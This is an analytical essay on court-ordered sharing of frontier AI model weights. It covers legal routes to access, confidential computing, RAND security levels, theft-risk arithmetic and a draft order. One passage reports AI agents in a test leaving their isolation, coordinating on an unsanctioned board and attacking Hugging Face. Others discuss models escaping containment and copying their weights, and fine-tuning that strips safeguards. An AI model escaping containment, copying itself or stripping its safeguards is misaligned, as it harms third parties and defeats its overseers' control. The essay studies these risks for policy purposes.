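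The majority was also concerned about a dispute in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude, reportedly in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law does not require a bad motive. It was enough that Anthropic controls how Claude behaves and might prevent it from doing what the military wants. The lack of a remote off switch did not change this, because the Pentagon would eventually need newer versions, which Anthropic would also train.

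Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluding that the law is aimed at deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism. This is unsurprising, since CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. But the criticism is reasonable, because on the majority's reading ordinary licence terms can make a company a security risk.

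Katsas was right that a buyer of AI depends on whoever trains the next version, but that is true of every closed model, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude itself was no riskier than other models of its kind. The remaining difference was Anthropic's refusal to change its terms. A designation can put heavy pressure on a company to give the government the access it wants, without ordering the company to share anything. The government also avoids having to show that the Defense Production Act covers its demand. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

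Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently, so Anthropic remains excluded under the 2018 law despite winning in San Francisco. On October 13 it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

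### Voluntary access before release

An executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly imposes no licensing requirement, so a developer can decline without violating the order.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto...* (October 2026) argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In the same month as the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer asked to participate voluntarily would have good reason to consider what might happen if it refused.

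The framework's safeguards are difficult to assess. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it in early November. Secrecy can be justified for test results that describe dangerous abilities. The rules on who can use a model, how agencies protect it and when their access ends are much less sensitive, and a developer needs them to judge the risk of taking part.

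### The European Commission's powers to inspect a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission compulsory powers over developers of general-purpose AI models. The developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since August 2, 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that a developer must keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The Commission can also make a request on behalf of its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, if the panel shows that it needs the information.

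Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause across the EU. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

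The article does not mention weights. An API is enough for many tests, such as checking whether a model will help someone find flaws in software. Evaluators need more access to examine the model's internal workings or to see how it behaves with its safeguards removed. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" covers such access, but a developer could offer to run the tests on its own computers under the evaluators' direction. That would often give the Commission what it needs without creating another copy of the weights.

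Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk identified in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding. A developer that refuses to provide information or access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can review the fine.

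It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers. They had been in force for only four months by early December 2026, and the Act does not require the Commission to announce a request for information or access. The Commission can also start with an informal dialogue, and may get the material without a formal demand. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission has less to enforce against them for now.

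The Act requires officials to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, respect trade secrets, protect the data with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties are sensible, but the Act largely leaves the Commission to judge what is "adequate" and sets no particular security standard for a building or computer that holds a frontier model.

### Researchers and the Digital Services Act

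Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives academics a separate right of access to data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Academics can use the data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. The article does not give them a general right to examine AI models, although it could cover data from a model that a platform uses to recommend posts or answer searches.

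A researcher applies to a national regulator, which decides whether to send the platform a reasoned request. To qualify, the researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who is funding the work and be able to secure the data. The data requested must be necessary for the project. The researcher must also publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time, but need not publish the underlying data.

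The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would create a serious security weakness or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the regulator decides whether to accept the proposal. This is better than letting a platform refuse access just by citing security.

Detailed rules for this system took effect on October 29, 2025. A regulator can specify how the researcher gets the data. One option is a secure processing environment, which is a controlled computer system where the researcher can analyse data but not take it away. The regulator can end access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

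The Act also gives qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. A developer can be expected to resist requests for private information about its model much more strongly than X resisted sharing public data.

### Review rooms in copyright cases

American litigants often need to see an opponent's secrets to prove their case. Courts can issue a protective order, which limits who sees the material and how they can use it. Competitors have sued one another over software for decades, so lawyers have well-tested rules for source code.

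Typically, the owner puts the code on a computer with no internet connection in a locked room. The other side's outside lawyers and approved experts can read it there and print a limited number of pages, but their client's employees usually cannot. The owner gets the experts' names in advance and can object to them, for example because they work for a competitor. Everyone has to return or destroy the material when the case ends. Anyone who breaks the order can face sanctions, including for contempt of court.

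In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit brought by authors in San Francisco, the two sides agreed to a similar arrangement for training data in September 2024. The authors' representatives could inspect the data at OpenAI's office, on a secured computer without internet access. They had to show identification, sign a log and leave their phones outside. They could take notes on a supplied computer but could not copy the data into them.

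The *New York Times* needed more than a reading room to search enormous datasets for its articles, so OpenAI provided virtual machines, which are software-based computers running on larger ones. In November 2024 the newspaper told the court that its lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names. The newspaper did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested.

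Whoever was at fault, the incident exposed a weakness in letting the owner run the inspection. Keeping the data on the owner's computers reduces the risk of theft, but the owner can interrupt the work and may be able to see what the inspectors are looking for. An order for a similar inspection of an AI model would need to protect the inspectors' searches and results as well as the developer's secrets. A neutral company could operate the computers, but that would add another organisation that might lose the data.

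### Trade agreements and source code

Governments have also limited their own power to demand source code. Under Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a country cannot make a company from another member hand over source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using the company's software. The ban addresses the fear that governments will make foreign companies give up technology in exchange for market access, then pass it to local competitors.

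The article makes an exception that lets regulators and courts require a company to preserve source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case, with "safeguards against unauthorized disclosure". A footnote protects the code's status as a trade secret. The agreement does not specify the safeguards.

The meaning of "specific" could be disputed. A regulator investigating a suspected fault in a self-driving car could clearly ask for the car's code. It is less clear that a country could demand code from every foreign developer before allowing any of their products on the market. Critics worry that these clauses will prevent routine checks on software that makes important decisions. A government could reply that checking a particular product before approval is a specific inspection or examination, which seems plausible.

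Article 19.16 also barely addresses giving technology to a rival. Its exception covers disclosure to public authorities, so an antitrust remedy that gave source code to a competitor would fall outside it. The remedy might still be lawful, because a court that punishes a proven violation is not setting a general condition for selling software. The EU's 2020 trade agreement with the United Kingdom avoids this uncertainty by expressly preserving the power of courts and competition authorities to order disclosure as a remedy.

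Model weights probably fall outside the USMCA ban, since they are not source code. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps", and the ban applies only to algorithms expressed in source code. A panel would have to stretch this fairly precise wording to cover weights, which no programmer writes. A developer could still argue that demanding weights defeats the purpose of the clause, since they are far more valuable than the code that runs them.

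### How the safeguards compare

| Route | Who gets access | What they can take away | Main protection for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The government or its contractor | Whatever the order requires the owner to supply | Payment and ordinary military security rules |
| EU AI Act | Commission officials and appointed experts | Information and test results, and possibly code | Limits on requests, cybersecurity and deletion |
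| Digital Services Act | Vetted researchers | Findings, and data if the regulator allows it | Vetting and a right to propose safer access |
| US protective order | Outside lawyers and approved experts | Notes and limited extracts | A controlled computer and court sanctions |
| USMCA exception | A regulator or court | Depends on national law | Safeguards that the agreement leaves undefined |

Protective orders offer the most detailed protection, partly because the owner helps to write them and can challenge individual experts. They have still failed because of ordinary mistakes. During Apple's patent litigation with Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers sent its employees a report without properly blacking out the terms of Apple's confidential licences. The judge ordered the law firm to pay more than $2 million in costs.

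Public authorities are also targets for hackers. After the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies broke into several federal agencies, US courts discovered in January 2021 that their own electronic filing system might have been compromised. They told lawyers to submit the most sensitive documents on paper or a secure device, and kept them on computers that were not connected to the network. This works for documents that a judge only has to read, but evaluating a frontier model requires running it, which takes much more hardware than a single offline computer.

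## Whether access to frontier weights could be administered safely

A court that opened a frontier model to rivals would have to decide who can use the model and where it runs. The developer could keep the weights and sell hosted access, a custodian could hold them, or each rival could have its own copy. Rivals gain freedom as the developer gives up control of the weights, but mistakes also become harder to correct.

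### The risks an order would create

Theft from a recipient is the hardest risk to put right, because an order to delete the weights does not reach the thief's copy. Know-how can leak too, and nobody can take it back. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, notes that a brief conversation can be enough to give away some of a developer's methods. If the developer's engineers had to help a rival run the model, the rival might learn how to train the next one.

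A recipient or its customers could also misuse the model, for example to attack other companies' computers. Whoever operates the model can cut off a customer it catches, but this does not undo the harm. If the recipient has its own copy of the weights, the developer has to rely on the recipient to notice and stop the misuse.

Someone who can alter a model's weights can remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training, can do this with relatively few examples and leave the model's abilities intact. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama model for less than $200 of computing, and evidence that even harmless training data can weaken safeguards. A rival adapting a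 model to give tax advice could therefore unintentionally make it more willing to help with a weapon. An operator can reverse the change by reloading the original version, as long as the altered one has not left the operator's computers.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another model's answers. Closing a user's account doesn't delete the answers they collected or the model they trained. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Distillation is slower than stealing a file, and the resulting model may be worse than the original, but good storage security cannot prevent it.

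A capable model may also escape weak containment without anyone stealing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Another OpenAI model later gained limited internet access during research. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now trains them without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

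A rival that received comparable weights would need comparable controls from the first day, despite having less experience of how the model behaves. If the model escaped, the rival could reverse the escape by finding and shutting down every running copy. But if the model had copied its weights to unmonitored computers, the loss would be as permanent as a theft.

### Four forms of delivery

| Form | What the recipient can do | What someone can monitor | What someone can revoke | Main remaining risk |
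|---|---|---|---|---|
| API use | Send requests and build products on the answers | Prompts, answers and volume of use | The account, at any time | Distillation, and misuse that the host fails to notice |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt a version of the model that stays with the host | Training data and the adapted version's behaviour, as well as use | The adapted version and the account | Weakened safeguards |
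| Sealed weights | Run and perhaps adapt a model that it cannot copy | Software changes and volume of use, and prompts if the sealed software allows it | The decryption key and the running service | Physical attacks on the hardware, and distillation |
| Full transfer | Run, study, alter and copy the model | Whatever the recipient shows an auditor | Legal permission, but not copies that have escaped | All of the risks, including permanent loss of control |

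With API access, the host can limit how quickly a customer sends requests, update the safeguards or withdraw the model, which helps when a recipient is careless. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, on the day its limited release began. A host can close a route like that, but if the contractor had held the weights, Anthropic could not have been sure that closing it was enough.

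If the developer hosts the model, it can read its rivals' prompts, which may reveal what they are building. A court could require a firewall between the developer's security staff and its product teams, as in the Northrop satellite decree. An independent host would protect rivals better.

Hosted fine-tuning lets a rival improve the model at a particular job without receiving the weights. The rival uploads examples, and the host trains and stores the adapted version. Fine-tuning can still weaken the model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes research that compromised the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But a host can test the adapted version before switching it on and withdraw it later. Toh and Jain point out that a provider can detect and stop this kind of abuse on its own system, but not once it has released the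 weights. The host still has to look for the abuse, and a patient attacker may spread harmful examples through a large set of ordinary ones.

Full transfer of the weights is the only form of access that lets a rival change the model however it wants and keep its work entirely private. It also lets the rival make more copies, perhaps for backups or an engineer's test machine. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes taking them from extra copies with weaker protection, which can work even when security is good everywhere else.

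### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects model weights while they are stored or sent over a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing tries to protect the weights during use as well, by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operating system and administrators should not be able to read.

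In a court-ordered arrangement, the developer would send encrypted weights to a custodian's data centre. When a computer there started, its processor would produce a signed record of the software it had loaded, a step called attestation. Whoever held the decryption key would compare the record with the approved software and release the key only if they matched. If someone had added a program to copy the weights, the record would differ and the weights would stay encrypted.

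The developer should not control the key alone, because it could shut out a rival by withholding the key. Gekker and colleagues note that in current systems the hardware vendor manages keys by default, which would give a company outside the case a good deal of power. It would be better for the custodian to hold the key under the supervision of an expert body.

Confidential computing no longer slows models much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with the protection on and off, using a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With it on, a well-configured model answered requests about 1 to 3 percent more slowly. Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent, which matters more for a rival that wants to adapt the model. Badly configured software lost 30 to 40 percent of its speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai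 and so have an interest in the technology, but their comparison is carefully controlled. They did not test whether the protection keeps attackers out.

There are good reasons to doubt that controlled access would stop the most capable attackers. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that weights sit unencrypted in the main memory of Nvidia's chips, where access controls prevent unauthorised software from reading them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds that current systems cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

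Physical access is a bigger weakness. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD responded to attacks on their processors by saying that their products are not designed to stop someone with physical access to the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that such technology should protect against precisely this threat. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers have accepted the weakness in return for speed, so users have to trust whoever houses the machines. If a rival kept the sealed weights in its own building, they would be in the hands of the party the seal was meant to keep out, and that rival would have a stronger motive to break in than the countries that host Urenco's centrifuges do. The machines should therefore be in a custodian's building.

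Engineers have proposed a stronger device called a secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant case, and accept only a few commands. Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years from production. They cite estimates that making one that could resist a well-funded state would take 18 months to four years. Users could still distill the model from its answers.

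Confidential computing can hide the rival's prompts from the custodian as well, which protects business secrets but makes misuse harder to detect. The approved software would need to check requests inside the protected environment and report suspicious ones, without sending the rest to the developer. AI developers and cloud companies are working on confidential systems for commercial use, but Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products.

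### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for judging whether a site can protect weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report and identified 38 ways to steal a model. Each security level (SL) describes the attackers a system can probably stop and includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the protection |
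|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and people making untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their ordinary operations | Confidential computing and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
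| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Companies cannot buy certification for these levels. RAND found that experts disagreed more about the higher levels.

At SL3, even authorised employees cannot handle the weights freely. A rival that wanted a full transfer so its engineers could experiment without restriction would have to give up much of that freedom to qualify. Under those limits, sealed weights in a custodian's data centre would serve it nearly as well as its own copy.

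Limiting how fast data can leave a building is one of the more promising protections, because weights are much larger than answers. Copying a one-terabyte model over a building's only outgoing connection would take about 93 days at one megabit per second, even if the thief used the whole connection. The same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of answers a second, which is plenty for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. Raising the limit a hundredfold would cut the copying time to less than a day. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits are effective and affordable.

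In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3 in 2026. Both estimates are informed judgements, because companies do not publish enough for outsiders to check them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues aims to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. SL5 is meant to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard would put the weights on a network with no outside connection, and it treats a misaligned model as a kind of disloyal insider.

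SL5 security would be very hard to reconcile with a competition remedy. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer could keep running a model for users at all under SL5. If a model is dangerous enough to need SL5, a court cannot sensibly order its delivery to a company that wants to offer it to customers online.

### The theft calculation

Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance of stealing the weights from any one site in a year. This is an assumption, because nobody has a reliable measurement. If the risk at each site is independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

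1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If each site has a 2 percent risk per year and the risks are independent, ten sites have about a 55 percent chance (0.98^30) of all getting through three years safely.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Developer alone for three years | 6% |
| Developer and one custodian for three years | 11% |
| Developer and four rivals for three years | 26% |
| Developer and nine rivals for three years | 45% |
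| Developer and nine rivals for six months | 10% |

The custodian could serve all nine rivals, so most of the additional risk in the 45 percent figure comes from making more copies, not from letting more companies use the model. Shorter access also lowers the risk. After six months, downloadable models may have caught up, which would make a theft matter less. But the lower figure only applies if the recipients delete their copies.

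Recipients are unlikely to be equally secure. If two of the nine rivals each faced a 10 percent yearly risk of losing the weights and the other eight sites stayed at 2 percent, the chance of at least one loss within three years would rise from 45 to 67 percent. Those two rivals alone would account for a 47 percent chance, slightly more than ten sites at 2 percent combined. Admitting recipients based on their average security would hide the risk added by the least secure ones.

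Attacks on different sites are also related. Ten companies would probably use the same chips and much of the same software, and RAND notes that state-backed groups find flaws in common products and reuse them at little additional cost. If the risk at each site stayed at 2 percent, the correlation would reduce the chance of at least one theft, because thefts would tend to happen together. If half of each site's risk came from a flaw common to all ten, the chance would be about 28 percent. If every flaw exposed either all ten sites or none, the chance would be 6 percent, the same as for a single site.

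That is less reassuring than it looks, because a flaw that opens ten sites is worth more to attackers, who would try harder to find it. If that raised the independent annual risk at each site to 3 percent, the chance of at least one theft across ten sites over three years would be 60 percent. The developer also couldn't avoid a common flaw by moving the weights to another certified site. The calculation can't forecast a theft, but it gives a court a strong reason to keep the number of copies small.

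### A model order

An order could deal with these risks by starting with hosted access and making each further step depend on evidence. Its main terms might read:

1. A company may apply if it has a credible plan to compete and poses no national security risk. It must name its owners and any contractors who would use the model, and qualify again each year.
2. An eligible company receives API access on terms at least as good as those of the developer's best customer. If it commits no serious breach for 30 days, it may also use hosted fine-tuning. It may use sealed weights at a custodian's site if it proves a specific need that hosted access cannot meet. This order does not authorise full transfer.
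3. The developer must not send weights to a custodian until independent testers have tried to break into the actual site and the expert body has certified it. The site must meet SL3, or SL4 if the model could seriously help someone carry out a mass attack. No custodian may receive a model that needs SL5. The parties must obtain any export licence first.
4. The host or custodian must record logins, training jobs, software changes and the volume of answers in a log that neither the developer nor the recipient can alter. The developer may see security warnings but not a recipient's prompts or plans. The expert body may examine prompts if it has reason to suspect misuse.
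5. Anyone who suspects theft, escape or serious misuse must tell the expert body within 24 hours and preserve the evidence. The host or custodian must immediately block the affected accounts and keys, stop any fine-tuning, and return to a version known to be safe.
6. The expert body may suspend access at once. It must give written reasons within two days, and the court must hear any challenge within seven. Access remains suspended until the expert body or the court restores it.
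7. Access to each model ends after 12 months, or 90 days after a comparable model becomes free to download. The custodian must then destroy its keys and copies, and an assessor must check that it has done so. The whole order expires after three years unless the court renews it.
8. The plaintiffs choose two members of the expert body, the developer chooses one, and those three choose two more. At least two members must have experience of defending systems against state-backed attackers. The developer pays for the body but cannot direct it.

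The expert body would have more power than Google's technical committee, which mostly advises. The difference is justified because a rival suspended wrongly might lose a week of business, while a week's delay in stopping a theft could mean permanently losing control of the weights. The developer would be tempted to raise false alarms to get rivals suspended, so the court should make it compensate them for reports made in bad faith.

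The developer's own site should have to pass the same tests as the custodian's. Otherwise the developer could demand SL4 from a custodian while protecting the model only at SL3 itself, and the security requirement would become another way to exclude competitors. If the developer's site failed, the court would know that the model was already at risk and should have that fixed first.

Any order with this many checks would be slow. Certifying a custodian could easily take three months, which is about how far the best closed models are ahead of downloadable ones. The order should therefore certify a site for all models up to a stated level of danger, so that a custodian could receive a new model within days. The rivals could use the API in the meantime.

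Some of the numbers in this draft are guesses, including the length of the 30-day trial. Thirty days is too short to reveal a thief who is willing to wait, but a much longer trial would take up the period when the model is commercially valuable. The 30-day trial is tolerable for hosted fine-tuning, because the host can withdraw access, but it would be reckless as the only test for a full transfer of the weights.

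### Whether hosted access leaves rivals dependent

A company that builds its products on a competitor's model risks having the competitor raise the price, slow the service or change the model without warning. The competitor may also become unable to provide the model at all. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for 18 days after the government's June letter. Rivals with their own copies might have kept serving customers whom the government's restrictions did not cover.

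An order can reduce the commercial danger by requiring equal treatment and giving a custodian a sealed copy of the weights, so that the developer cannot easily cut off a rival's access. It cannot rule out government interference with the custodian, but a rival can prepare for that by keeping a downloadable model as a backup, even if it is a few months behind.

A full transfer would not make the rival independent for long either. The rival would own a copy of this year's model but would still need the developer for next year's, unless it learned to train its own. It could fund that training with revenue it earned using hosted access. To discourage permanent dependence, a court could also use a falling cap, as in the Google judgment, to gradually reduce the share of a rival's business that may rely on the developer's model.

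This reply is weakest for a company that needs to study or change the model's internals, perhaps to develop a new training method. Hosted fine-tuning would not be enough for that. Sealed weights might be enough if the custodian agreed to run the company's experiments, but each additional operation would give an attacker another possible way to extract the weights. An order that refused a full transfer would therefore prevent some useful research.

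### Whether courts have the expertise

Judges know little about protecting computers from foreign intelligence services, and in *Trinko* the Supreme Court warned against having them run even a telephone network. Under the model order, engineers test the site, the expert body decides whether it is safe enough, and the judge checks only that the body followed the order and had evidence for its decision. Courts already review the decisions of specialist agencies in much the same way.

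A better version of the objection is that experts do not yet have reliable tests. Gekker and colleagues say that organisations and regulators lack practical ways to verify whether a company meets AI security standards. No commercial service can fully imitate an attack by the most capable states, so a site can pass its tests and still be breached in a real one. Several of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and would benefit from more demand, but that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate how poor the current tests are.

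Official standards are also unfinished. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a draft written for NIST, the US standards agency, which took comments until late September. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a separate framework for AI data centres. FAI, an American think tank, found that existing standards seldom deal properly with signals that leak from equipment, except in classified buildings.

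Given this uncertainty, the order can make refusal the default. If the experts cannot certify a site, the weights stay where they are and the rivals keep their hosted access. Having one custodian to examine instead of nine rivals also helps. Gekker and colleagues suggest borrowing from nuclear regulation, in which government inspectors work full time at each reactor. An inspector at the custodian's site would see changes that an annual test would miss. A court could not afford to put one in every rival's data centre, and probably could not find enough qualified people.

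### Whether wider access is safer

Supporters of open models argue that it is dangerous to let a few companies control powerful AI. Gomes makes a strong case that restrictions can move risk without reducing it. People who cannot get a model legally may use smuggled chips, switch to providers in countries with weaker rules, or run modified models where nobody can monitor them. US prosecutors said one network had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Gomes also points out that most countries cannot train a frontier model, so they depend on the decisions of the few foreign companies that provide access.

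Leaving frontier weights with a single developer also creates safety risks. One mistake by that developer can affect all its customers, and it can use its power for political ends. Outside researchers may find flaws that its staff have missed or would prefer not to discuss. If several companies had the weights, the public would not have to rely on one company's account of what its model can do.

But an order for a few rivals would do little about most of this. It would give the weights to perhaps four more companies, probably in the same country, while researchers abroad and governments without data centres got nothing. That would be a small reduction in concentration in return for a 26 percent risk of theft across the developer and four rivals. Hosted access for many more users would spread the benefits further without adding copies of the weights, and a court or regulator could give independent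 researchers a right to test the model.

Hosted access leaves the developer with a lot of power, which is the best remaining argument for distributing the weights. A custodian and an independent expert body would limit that power but could abuse their own. Gomes favours controls built into chips, which would enforce some of the rules while letting people use open weights, and does not propose uncontrolled release. If those controls became reliable, the case for sharing weights more widely would be considerably stronger. Until then, wider access is easiest to defend when people can already download an equivalent model, because one more copy adds little danger, but in that case a rival would seldom need a court order.
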